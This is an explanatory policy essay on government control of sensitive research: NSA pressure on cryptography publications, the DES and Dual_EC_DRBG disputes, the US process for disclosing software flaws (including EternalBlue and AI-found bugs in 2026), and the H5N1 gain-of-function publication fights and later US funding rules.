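The NSA regarded the Diffie-Hellman method as classified, although its inventors had used no classified material. In July 1977 a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was planning a symposium at Cornell University that October. He warned that publishing work on cryptography might violate arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

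Hellman had already asked the agency which topics to avoid, and its staff would not tell him. Authors without clearance had faced the same problem with the AEC's secret declassification guide. Stanford's lawyer now concluded that publication was legal, but warned Hellman that if a court convicted him, "we can't go to jail for you" (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014, in Stanford's alumni magazine). Two of Hellman's students were due to speak, but on the lawyer's advice they stood silently on stage while Hellman presented their work, because the university could defend him more easily. The government took no action.

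The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. Johnson agrees, but adds that people inside the agency were already considering using export law to stop publication, and that Meyer was pushing the idea. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying export law to publications was unconstitutional, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

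Patent law gave the government a stronger power. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to tell nobody but federal agents how it worked, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the order gave no reason or duration and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. Public pressure had taken the place of an appeal, and inventors whose cases drew no press coverage would not have had it.

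In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, agreed to show the NSA grant proposals on cryptography, but refused to accept objections that came without reasons. The NSA had let Rivest's earlier proposal through because it was too vague for reviewers to spot the threat. In 1980 the agency objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that his results would be classified, and took NSF money instead. His grant required him to submit potentially classifiable results and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

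### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA at almost the same time that Meyer sent his letter. He first tried legislation, and the agency's lawyers drafted a bill for a US Cryptologic Board that could restrict sensitive work for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls on commerce, and the bill failed.

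Inman had more success in person. At Berkeley, he made no progress with a hostile faculty for an hour, until a vice chancellor asked them how they would deal with the danger if the admiral was telling the truth. The two sides then began to discuss compromises. In January 1979, Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He acknowledged a conflict between academic freedom and national security and called for a dialogue. He said that while some people feared the government had too much power over outside cryptography, "my concern is that the government has too little."

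The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's own general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they could not judge the need for secrecy without security clearances, which they had not sought. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial:

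1. The NSA, after consulting the professional societies, announces which subjects it wants to see.
2. An author sends the agency a manuscript at the same time as sending it to a journal.
3. The agency promptly returns it with any requested changes, cuts or delays, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
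5. Neither the author nor the journal has to comply.

Davida, the only member to dissent, opposed any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers, raised security concerns about two, and resolved both cases with the authors. Johnson concludes that the threat to free speech was more imagined than real, and notes that the NSA helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted. The figures are weaker evidence that the system protected security, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit the paper. NSA officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper would be published without being caught. As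 with Gregory Breit's wartime committee on fission papers, the field's small size made review easier. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the work. He doubted that other sciences met these conditions.

The arrangement lasted about a decade. In August 1989 the *New York Times* reported that a paper on codes had been released despite the government's objections, and Davida complained that the NSA had "bullied the academic community" (quoted in MDWiki's *George Davida*). Inman later said that the system collapsed because cryptography had come to have too many uses. He also told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage he had feared came slowly, because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption even when they could get it. By 2014 he was worried about foreign theft of American companies' secrets, and said he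 would now ask how quickly good encryption could reach those companies.

### DES as a test of trust

The academics had a particular reason to distrust the NSA. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards began looking for a cipher to protect unclassified government data, and it asked the NSA to judge the candidates. IBM submitted the winning cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Critics of DES had two complaints.

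The first was the length of the key. DES uses a key of 56 binary digits, or bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. An attacker can build a machine to try them all, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. This made the search 256 times quicker than with 64 bits. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could search every key in between six months and ten years.

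The second complaint was about the S-boxes, the tables DES uses to substitute one group of bits for another. They were clearly not random, and IBM would not fully explain how it had designed them because the NSA had asked it not to. Some researchers suspected a trapdoor that would let the agency read encrypted messages.

The Senate committee investigated both complaints in a classified study and published only a summary. The committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Critics could not check this conclusion because they could not read the evidence.

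The suspicion about the S-boxes was wrong. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences in the results to work out the key. The attack broke several other ciphers but was of little practical use against DES. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that IBM and the NSA had both known of the attack by 1974, and that IBM had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers.

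Secrecy therefore preserved a method of attack for about sixteen years. It also left civilian designers to build ciphers with a weakness the NSA knew about, and made a real improvement to DES look like sabotage to outsiders.

The critics were largely right about the key. Inman said in 1979 that the charge of tampering to weaken DES was "totally false". In 1992 the agency told the journalist Joe Abernathy in a written statement that it "did not impose or attempt to impose any weakness on the DES". *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) published the statement in full. The agency's push for a 48-bit key is hard to reconcile with that statement. Inman has since said that the aim was a cipher good enough to stop a company's competitors, but not a country with a serious codebreaking effort. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that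 found a DES key in less than three days. The Senate committee's forecast that DES would last at least five to ten years had held, but many banks and companies were still using the cipher.

The NSA was slow to release its records of these disputes. In *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, Schneier (2021) reported the release of a 1996 internal history whose author's name was still classified.

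### Dual_EC_DRBG

The Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, continued to depend on the NSA. In a 1989 memorandum, the two agencies agreed that NIST would ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms. A joint group, with three members from each agency, would review new security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies disagreed, NIST could not act until they or their superiors settled the matter. The NSA told Abernathy that the memorandum gave it no veto, but it could at least delay a standard.

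In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Computers make cryptographic keys from the output of such generators, so anyone who can predict the output can often work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed public values, and nobody had explained publicly how the NSA chose them. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the values could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number, they could observe a short stretch of output and predict everything that followed. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone had done this deliberately, and NIST kept the generator.

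In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. The *Times* said that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw found in 2007. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. Nobody has publicly produced the secret number, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked documents and on a design that made a trapdoor possible. In 2015 the NSA's former research director wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC_DRBG as soon as outsiders found the danger.

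The S-boxes in DES looked suspicious, but nobody had shown how a trapdoor in them would work. Shumow and Ferguson had shown how one would work in Dual_EC_DRBG, and outsiders could check this. Even an innocent designer could not have proved that nobody held the secret number, so the sensible response in 2007 would have been to replace the values or withdraw the generator.

NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the reports, and in April 2014 removed it from the draft of a revised standard. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's procedures that year told it to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted written rules for developing standards, which commit it to publishing drafts for comment and being open about who contributed to them. Since 1997, when it began looking for a replacement for DES, NIST has also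 chosen some ciphers by public competition. Researchers from any country can enter, and they publish attacks on each other's designs before NIST decides. They still cannot test a design against an attack that only the NSA knows, and federal law still requires NIST to consult the agency.

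## How the US government decides whether to disclose software flaws

The NSA's two jobs, reading foreign messages and protecting American ones, also conflict when the agency finds a flaw in ordinary software. It can tell the maker, who can repair the flaw, or say nothing and use the flaw to break into foreign computers. Specialists call a flaw that the maker does not know about a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit. If the agency reports a zero-day, it gradually loses a way to spy as users install the repair. Keeping the flaw secret leaves Americans exposed, because their hospitals and banks often run the same software as the agency's targets.

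Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is Washington jargon for agencies' interests in a decision. The procedure was secret until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts traffic to many websites. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the VEP to show that the government would have reported such a flaw.

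It did not mention that agencies had not followed the procedure from 2010 to 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that in those years the NSA had reviewed the software flaws it held without bringing them to the National Security Council, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

### The 2017 charter

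The government released the 2010 rules in 2016 because of a lawsuit, and the White House published a revised charter in November 2017. An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat. A flaw goes through these steps:

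1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, which is not publicly known, describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
4. If any object, specialists from the agencies involved hold talks within seven business days to look for an agreement.
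5. If they fail, the board decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote. An agency that disputes the result can appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days where possible.

The board reviews each withheld flaw every year until it is disclosed, becomes public or is fixed. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to decide whether to disclose it. The board can also warn only selected organisations or limit how agencies use the flaw.

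The charter tells the board to weigh four kinds of considerations. The first is defense, which includes how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix. The second is the flaw's value to intelligence agencies, police and the military, and whether they have another way to get the same information. The third and fourth are the government's relations with companies and with other countries. The 2017 version of the charter gives priority to the public's interest in security unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

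No formula combines these answers. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from a flaw, because it can't tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain its code. Civil liberties groups objected to the earlier charter because only government agencies took part, and they are still the only participants.

### What escapes review

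Agencies do not have to submit flaws that they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a similar understanding. They report these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. The charter also exempts flaws found in open, unclassified research that the government funds. It does not count poor configuration or a device's lack of security features as a flaw.

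The exemption for purchases is hard to defend. A seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exempt flaws are among those most likely to be known to others already. An agency might promise not to tell the software's maker because the seller would otherwise take the flaw to another buyer, but that does not explain why the other agencies should have no say before it makes the promise.

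### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known flaw that the NSA kept was in the file-sharing service of Microsoft Windows, and the agency's exploit for it became known as EternalBlue. In May 2017 the *Washington Post*, citing former officials, reported that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but the exploit was producing valuable intelligence. If the dates are right, the NSA first decided to keep the flaw during the years when, by Daniel's account, the interagency process was not working.

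In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. The public still does not know who they were. After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

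The repair had been available for two months, so WannaCry mainly hit machines whose owners had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given owners years to install it rather than weeks, though it would not have protected organisations that never update their software. The repair could also have reached Windows XP users before Microsoft ended normal support for that version in 2014.

The theft also created a danger that the board cannot assess by reviewing flaws one at a time. Even if someone else is unlikely to find a particular flaw, a thief can take the whole collection at once.

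The White House published the charter six months after WannaCry. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern at the time about lost government hacking tools. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a major flaw in Windows 10. A *Washington Post* article, quoted in OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020), called this a major shift in the agency's approach, but one disclosure that the agency chose to announce is weak evidence of what it usually does.

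### How often others find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is easier to justify if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group to which RAND gave the pseudonym Busby. According to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*, many of Busby's members had worked for governments, and the group had supplied exploits to governments.

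Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile, and less than 1% in a typical ninety days. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted about eighteen months or less. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed the average and put it closer to one year.

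The study's main advantage is that Busby's exploits are probably similar to those that governments hold. But as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out, RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics mostly worry about foreign spies finding them in secret. A foreign agency that found one of Busby's flaws would also have kept it secret, so RAND would not have counted the discovery.

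*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how many serious software flaws had been reported by at least two separate parties. It used reports of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. According to Naked Security, the first version, in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that others rediscovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. It also suggested that flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

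Some of the Chrome duplicates turned out to come from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw more than once. In October, Herr and colleagues published a corrected count of 2,679 flaws, with an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. They also removed the section on flaws held by intelligence agencies.

The two studies observed different people. Many people who report browser flaws do so for rewards, and they often use similar tools, so they may duplicate each other's work more than a government's specialists would. On the other hand, Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the maker issued a fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. Their method therefore misses later discoveries, which matter for a flaw that nobody fixes for years.

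The difference between the estimates grows with time. If each year others find a share r of the retained flaws they haven't yet found, the total share found after t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. If an agency kept 100 flaws for five years, others would find about 25 of them at RAND's annual rate of 5.7%, about 49 at the corrected rate of 12.7%, and about 56 at 15%, the low end of the original estimate.

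The risk that someone else will find a flaw probably falls over time, but these calculations assume it stays the same every year. More than 60% of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. RAND also found that when others discovered an exploit's flaw, they often did so within a year. Flaws that nobody else finds in that time are probably harder to find, so the five-year figures may be too high. But the early rediscoveries are also an argument against waiting twelve months for the first review.

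The figures also count against the exemption for purchases. Exploits that Busby had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Even a low rate of rediscovery would not settle whether the government should keep flaws secret. The security expert Dan Geer, quoted by OODA Loop, asks whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. Repairing one flaw noticeably reduces the ways into a program that has six, but achieves almost nothing if there are six thousand, because an attacker will use another. Ablon and Bogart's low rate could mean that a program has very many flaws, or a few that are hard to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of the Chrome and Firefox reward programmes, found that discovering and repairing flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any.

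### AI and the shrinking value of a secret flaw

Both 2017 estimates come from a time when finding a serious flaw took considerable skill. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system, complained that people were flooding the project's private security list with reports of the same AI-found flaws. He wrote that such flaws are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware). According to the project's documentation, several researchers often find the same one on the same day (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*). That October, two members of a defence consortium led by OpenAI independently found the same severe flaw in PHP, a programming language used in tens of millions of web applications (Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*).

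Researchers have not yet measured a new annual rate, but a modest rise would be enough to undermine the VEP's timetable. If others had a 10% chance each month of finding a retained flaw, they would find 72% of such flaws before the first annual review. Attackers can also exploit flaws sooner. Busby's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, whereas AI models can now do it in hours, according to *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* in The Indian Express.

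This strengthens the case for disclosure, and an agency that can find replacements easily also loses less by reporting a flaw. But disclosure protects people only if the software's maker can keep up with repairs. In May 2026 Microsoft engineers were struggling to repair flaws as fast as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found them, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. Details of the PHP flaw leaked more than twelve hours before the repair was due.

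There is also some doubt about how dangerous the AI-found flaws are. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, said they tend to be exotic and hard for attackers to use. The Linux and PHP reports concern code that anyone can read and give to a model, so rediscovery may be slower in products whose code is private.

In response, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse for reports of flaws, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle (White House, 2026). According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and passes the rest on for repair. Companies take part voluntarily. The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, but the officials in charge include the director of the NSA, according to Steptoe, a law firm.

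A company that reports an unrepaired flaw to Gold Eagle therefore has to trust the NSA not to use the flaw before it is repaired. The 2017 charter appears to still be in force, and the security company Rapid7 has called for updating the process to account for AI.

### What the public can judge

By law, ODNI must tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many they disclosed. It must also produce an unclassified appendix for the public. The requirement dates from 2018, but by early 2025 only the appendix for fiscal 2023 had appeared. Senator Ron Wyden published it in January 2025.

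According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 29 new submissions and ten it had reconsidered from earlier years. The number since repaired is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it, even though the charter expects the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up with the maker. The ten reconsidered flaws suggest that the reviews sometimes change a decision. ODNI did not say how long the government had kept them or whether someone else had found them, which would have been direct evidence on rediscovery.

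Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, but the published count of 29 disclosures from new submissions in 2023 is not enough to check this. The government would have withheld about three new submissions if it disclosed 90% of them, 29 if it disclosed half, and 261 if it disclosed a tenth. Even an accurate figure of 90% could mislead, because it would count a minor flaw the same as one as serious as EternalBlue and leave out the flaws exempt from review.

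The committees receive more information than the public does, so the process has some accountability. But Wyden's office told Zero Day that the public cannot see how often agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them, or how many decisions follow an appeal.

The reporting duty is the only part of the process written into law. A president can change the rest, but the administration must notify the committees. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher and former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zero Day that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, could easily make keeping flaws secret the default. The public would find it hard to tell whether that had happened without knowing how many flaws the government keeps.

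## Bird-flu papers, toxin designs and the control of biological results

When the NSA reports a software flaw, the maker can usually fix it. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus more dangerous often has nobody to tell who could fix the problem, since a vaccine may take years and may not work. American biologists do most of their work in open laboratories, and under NSDD-189 the government does not restrict unclassified basic research. For many years authors and journal editors therefore decided what to publish, and the government could only advise them.

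### Editors and their advisers

In February 2003, at a scientific meeting in Denver, 32 journal editors issued a joint statement on research that could help someone make biological weapons. They asked their colleagues to set up ways of reviewing such papers and to remove information that would endanger the public. Park reports in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that they also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to verify the work. These requests conflict when the method itself is the dangerous information, and each editor had to settle that conflict alone.

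The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists and security experts, to advise on such cases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran the board's office. In 2005, in one of its first cases, the board reviewed a paper accepted by *Science* on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The board voted unanimously for publication. According to *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022), the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have "published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise".

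### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, and nearly everyone who catches it gets it from birds. By 2016 doctors had recorded 854 human cases, and 52% of the patients had died. The true death rate is probably lower because mild cases often go unrecorded. By comparison, the 1918 flu killed about 2.5% of the people it infected.

In 2011 two teams made strains of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals whose response to flu is most like ours. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. The NIH helped fund both projects. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate that a strain that spread between people and was as deadly as ordinary H5N1 could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. The laboratory strains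 were less deadly than ordinary H5N1, at least in ferrets.

The NSABB reviewed both papers that autumn. In December 2011 the government announced the board's advice to publish the general findings but leave out the details of the methods. This was the first time the board had recommended redaction. The journals delayed publication but wanted the government to give researchers with a legitimate need a way to get the missing details.

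Three senior NIH officials, including Anthony Fauci and the agency's director, Francis Collins, defended the experiments in the *Washington Post* on 30 December, under the headline "A flu risk worth taking". Supporters argued that nature was more likely than a laboratory to cause a pandemic, and that knowing how the virus could adapt would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early. The officials may have been right, but their agency had funded the work and ran the office of the board judging it. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

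In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, agreed to stop such experiments for sixty days, and later extended the pause to about a year. The pause could not make the results secret again, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta, and reviewers and board members had read the manuscripts.

In February a World Health Organization panel of experts, including flu virologists, called for full publication (SEJ's *Policy On High-Risk Biological Research Tightened*). The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider the revised papers and further arguments about their benefits to public health. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this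 result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why redaction failed

The board could only advise, so the authors and editors could have published everything in December 2011. They were willing to wait, but the government had asked them to withhold the methods from the public without having a workable way to give those methods to anyone else.

Health officials tracking H5N1 in Asia and Egypt had a strong claim to see the details, as did vaccine researchers in many countries. But if authors agreed to withhold the methods from the public, American export rules might have required them to get a licence before sending the methods abroad. Classifying the results would have shut out nearly all of these officials and researchers. In 2016, four years after the dispute, the NSABB reported that attempts to build a system for sharing unclassified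 results only with those who need them had been "challenging and to date unsuccessful" (quoted by Evans and colleagues). The board added that the government has no authority to require redactions in a paper it does not own or control.

The secret also seemed unlikely to last. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, so withholding only one paper would have achieved little, and a third group might have followed. Because of this experience, *Nature* decided in 2012 against redacting key findings. Its editor, Philip Campbell, told the National Academies that in 2015 and 2016 the journal had six papers it thought needed a technical assessment of their risks, and that it rejected none of them because of those risks.

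Critics of letting scientists decide what to publish answer that authors and editors are poorly placed to judge. They rarely know what intelligence agencies know about potential attackers, and publication advances their careers or their journals. Michael Imperiale, himself a biologist, told the National Academies that neither reviewers nor editors are trained to recognise dual-use research of concern, the official term for dual-use work whose results someone could directly misapply to do great harm. He thought it unfair to ask journals to screen for it.

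Evans and colleagues conclude that a government may sometimes be justified in restricting a dangerous result to people who need it for protection. But they want outside oversight of the censor, and do not want an agency to censor research solely on its own judgment of harms and benefits, because repressive governments justify censorship in the same way. In 2012 the United States government had no power to censor the flu papers, and no one was in place to oversee the use of such a power.

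### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government claimed the power to stop Fouchier's paper. European export rules cover knowledge about certain dangerous pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves, and Dutch officials said Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He argued that the rules exempt basic scientific research. He first threatened to publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

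Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed the licence. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

Kawaoka sent similar research from Wisconsin to a journal in London and faced no such dispute. Although both papers posed much the same danger, the legal risk of publishing therefore depended on where the author worked and how that country's government interpreted its export rules. The Dutch government also made its claim very late, after other scientists had reviewed the paper and two expert bodies had debated it.

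### From publication to funding

The viruses already existed when the NSABB saw the manuscripts, and keeping the methods secret would not have prevented a laboratory accident. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such research, complains in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody carried out a risk-benefit analysis before the work began, and that the government commissioned a large study only after the controversy. He also argues that the experiments could not predict the next pandemic. Imperiale wanted funders to identify worrying projects at the start so that journals would not have to deal with them later.

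US policy gradually moved in this direction. On 29 March 2012, as the NSABB met, the government issued rules for research it funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. If an agency could not reduce a project's risks in other ways, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or end its funding, according to *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, also began to review proposals to make H5N1 spread between mammals before funding them.

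The 2012 rules applied only when a project involved both a listed agent and one of seven types of experiment. Speakers at the National Academies called this too broad, because it caught harmless work on listed viruses, and too narrow, because it missed dangerous work on other viruses and anything its drafters had not foreseen. The rules also depended on researchers recognising the danger. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, said that few of his colleagues knew much about the NSABB or these concerns.

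In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" studies of influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute concerns work that makes a pathogen more contagious or deadlier. In 2016 the NSABB concluded that some of these experiments should not be done because the risks outweighed the benefits.

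HHS ended the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review. When the NIH wanted to fund a project likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the proposal to a panel of officials. HHS did not publish the panel's membership or its assessments. In 2019 the news staff of *Science* revealed that HHS had approved further flu experiments by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups without announcing it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby objected that the public could not see why the government thought the benefits justified the risk. HHS said that publishing the reviews could reveal confidential parts of grant applications.

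The confidentiality of grant applications is a reason to remove passages from a review, but a poor reason to conceal the reviewers' names. The panel saw only the proposals that the funding agency chose to send. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments, allowed almost all of them, and never examined NIH-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH maintained that the Wuhan work did not meet the definition that would have required review. A high approval rate alone does not show that a panel is lax, since researchers may avoid proposing work they expect it to reject. Without the assessments, outsiders could not tell whether the panel had been careful.

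In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how laboratory safety staff understood the 2024 policy, say the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. The replacement came more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

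### The rules in late 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaces the 2012 and 2014 dual-use rules, the 2017 review guidance and the 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. The ban applies to projects that could seriously harm society and that aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it resist a vaccine. The definition covers any biological agent, so researchers can no longer rely on a list of 15.

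Work that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get money, after a longer review:

1. The researcher states in writing whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and the university certifies the application.
2. A university panel of at least five people with scientific expertise works with the researcher to assess the risks and benefits. Together they change the experiment so that it will not produce a banned outcome.
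3. A single federal review body examines the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
4. The funding agency decides.
5. The university panel checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours.

People who fail to recognise and report such work, or make false statements about it, can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said raised no concern, but the rule sets no minimum. A researcher who wrongly clears a project will therefore usually escape an audit.

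The policy addresses some of the complaints about the 2017 panel. The new body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report its recommendations to the public each year, though it may leave out sensitive security and commercial information. Calling it an "independent third-party" body, as the policy does, overstates its independence, because the funding agencies create it and its members include government officials. The agencies report to the White House each year on the research it reviews, but the policy does not require an agency that rejects its advice to explain why publicly.

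Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and thinks it would bar experiments like the two on H5N1. He is probably right, given the definition's wording, although a footnote says officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and drugs. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Both could be right, because researchers sometimes have to alter a virus to learn how it evades a vaccine. The policy's effect will depend largely on how the review body interprets "substantial risk".

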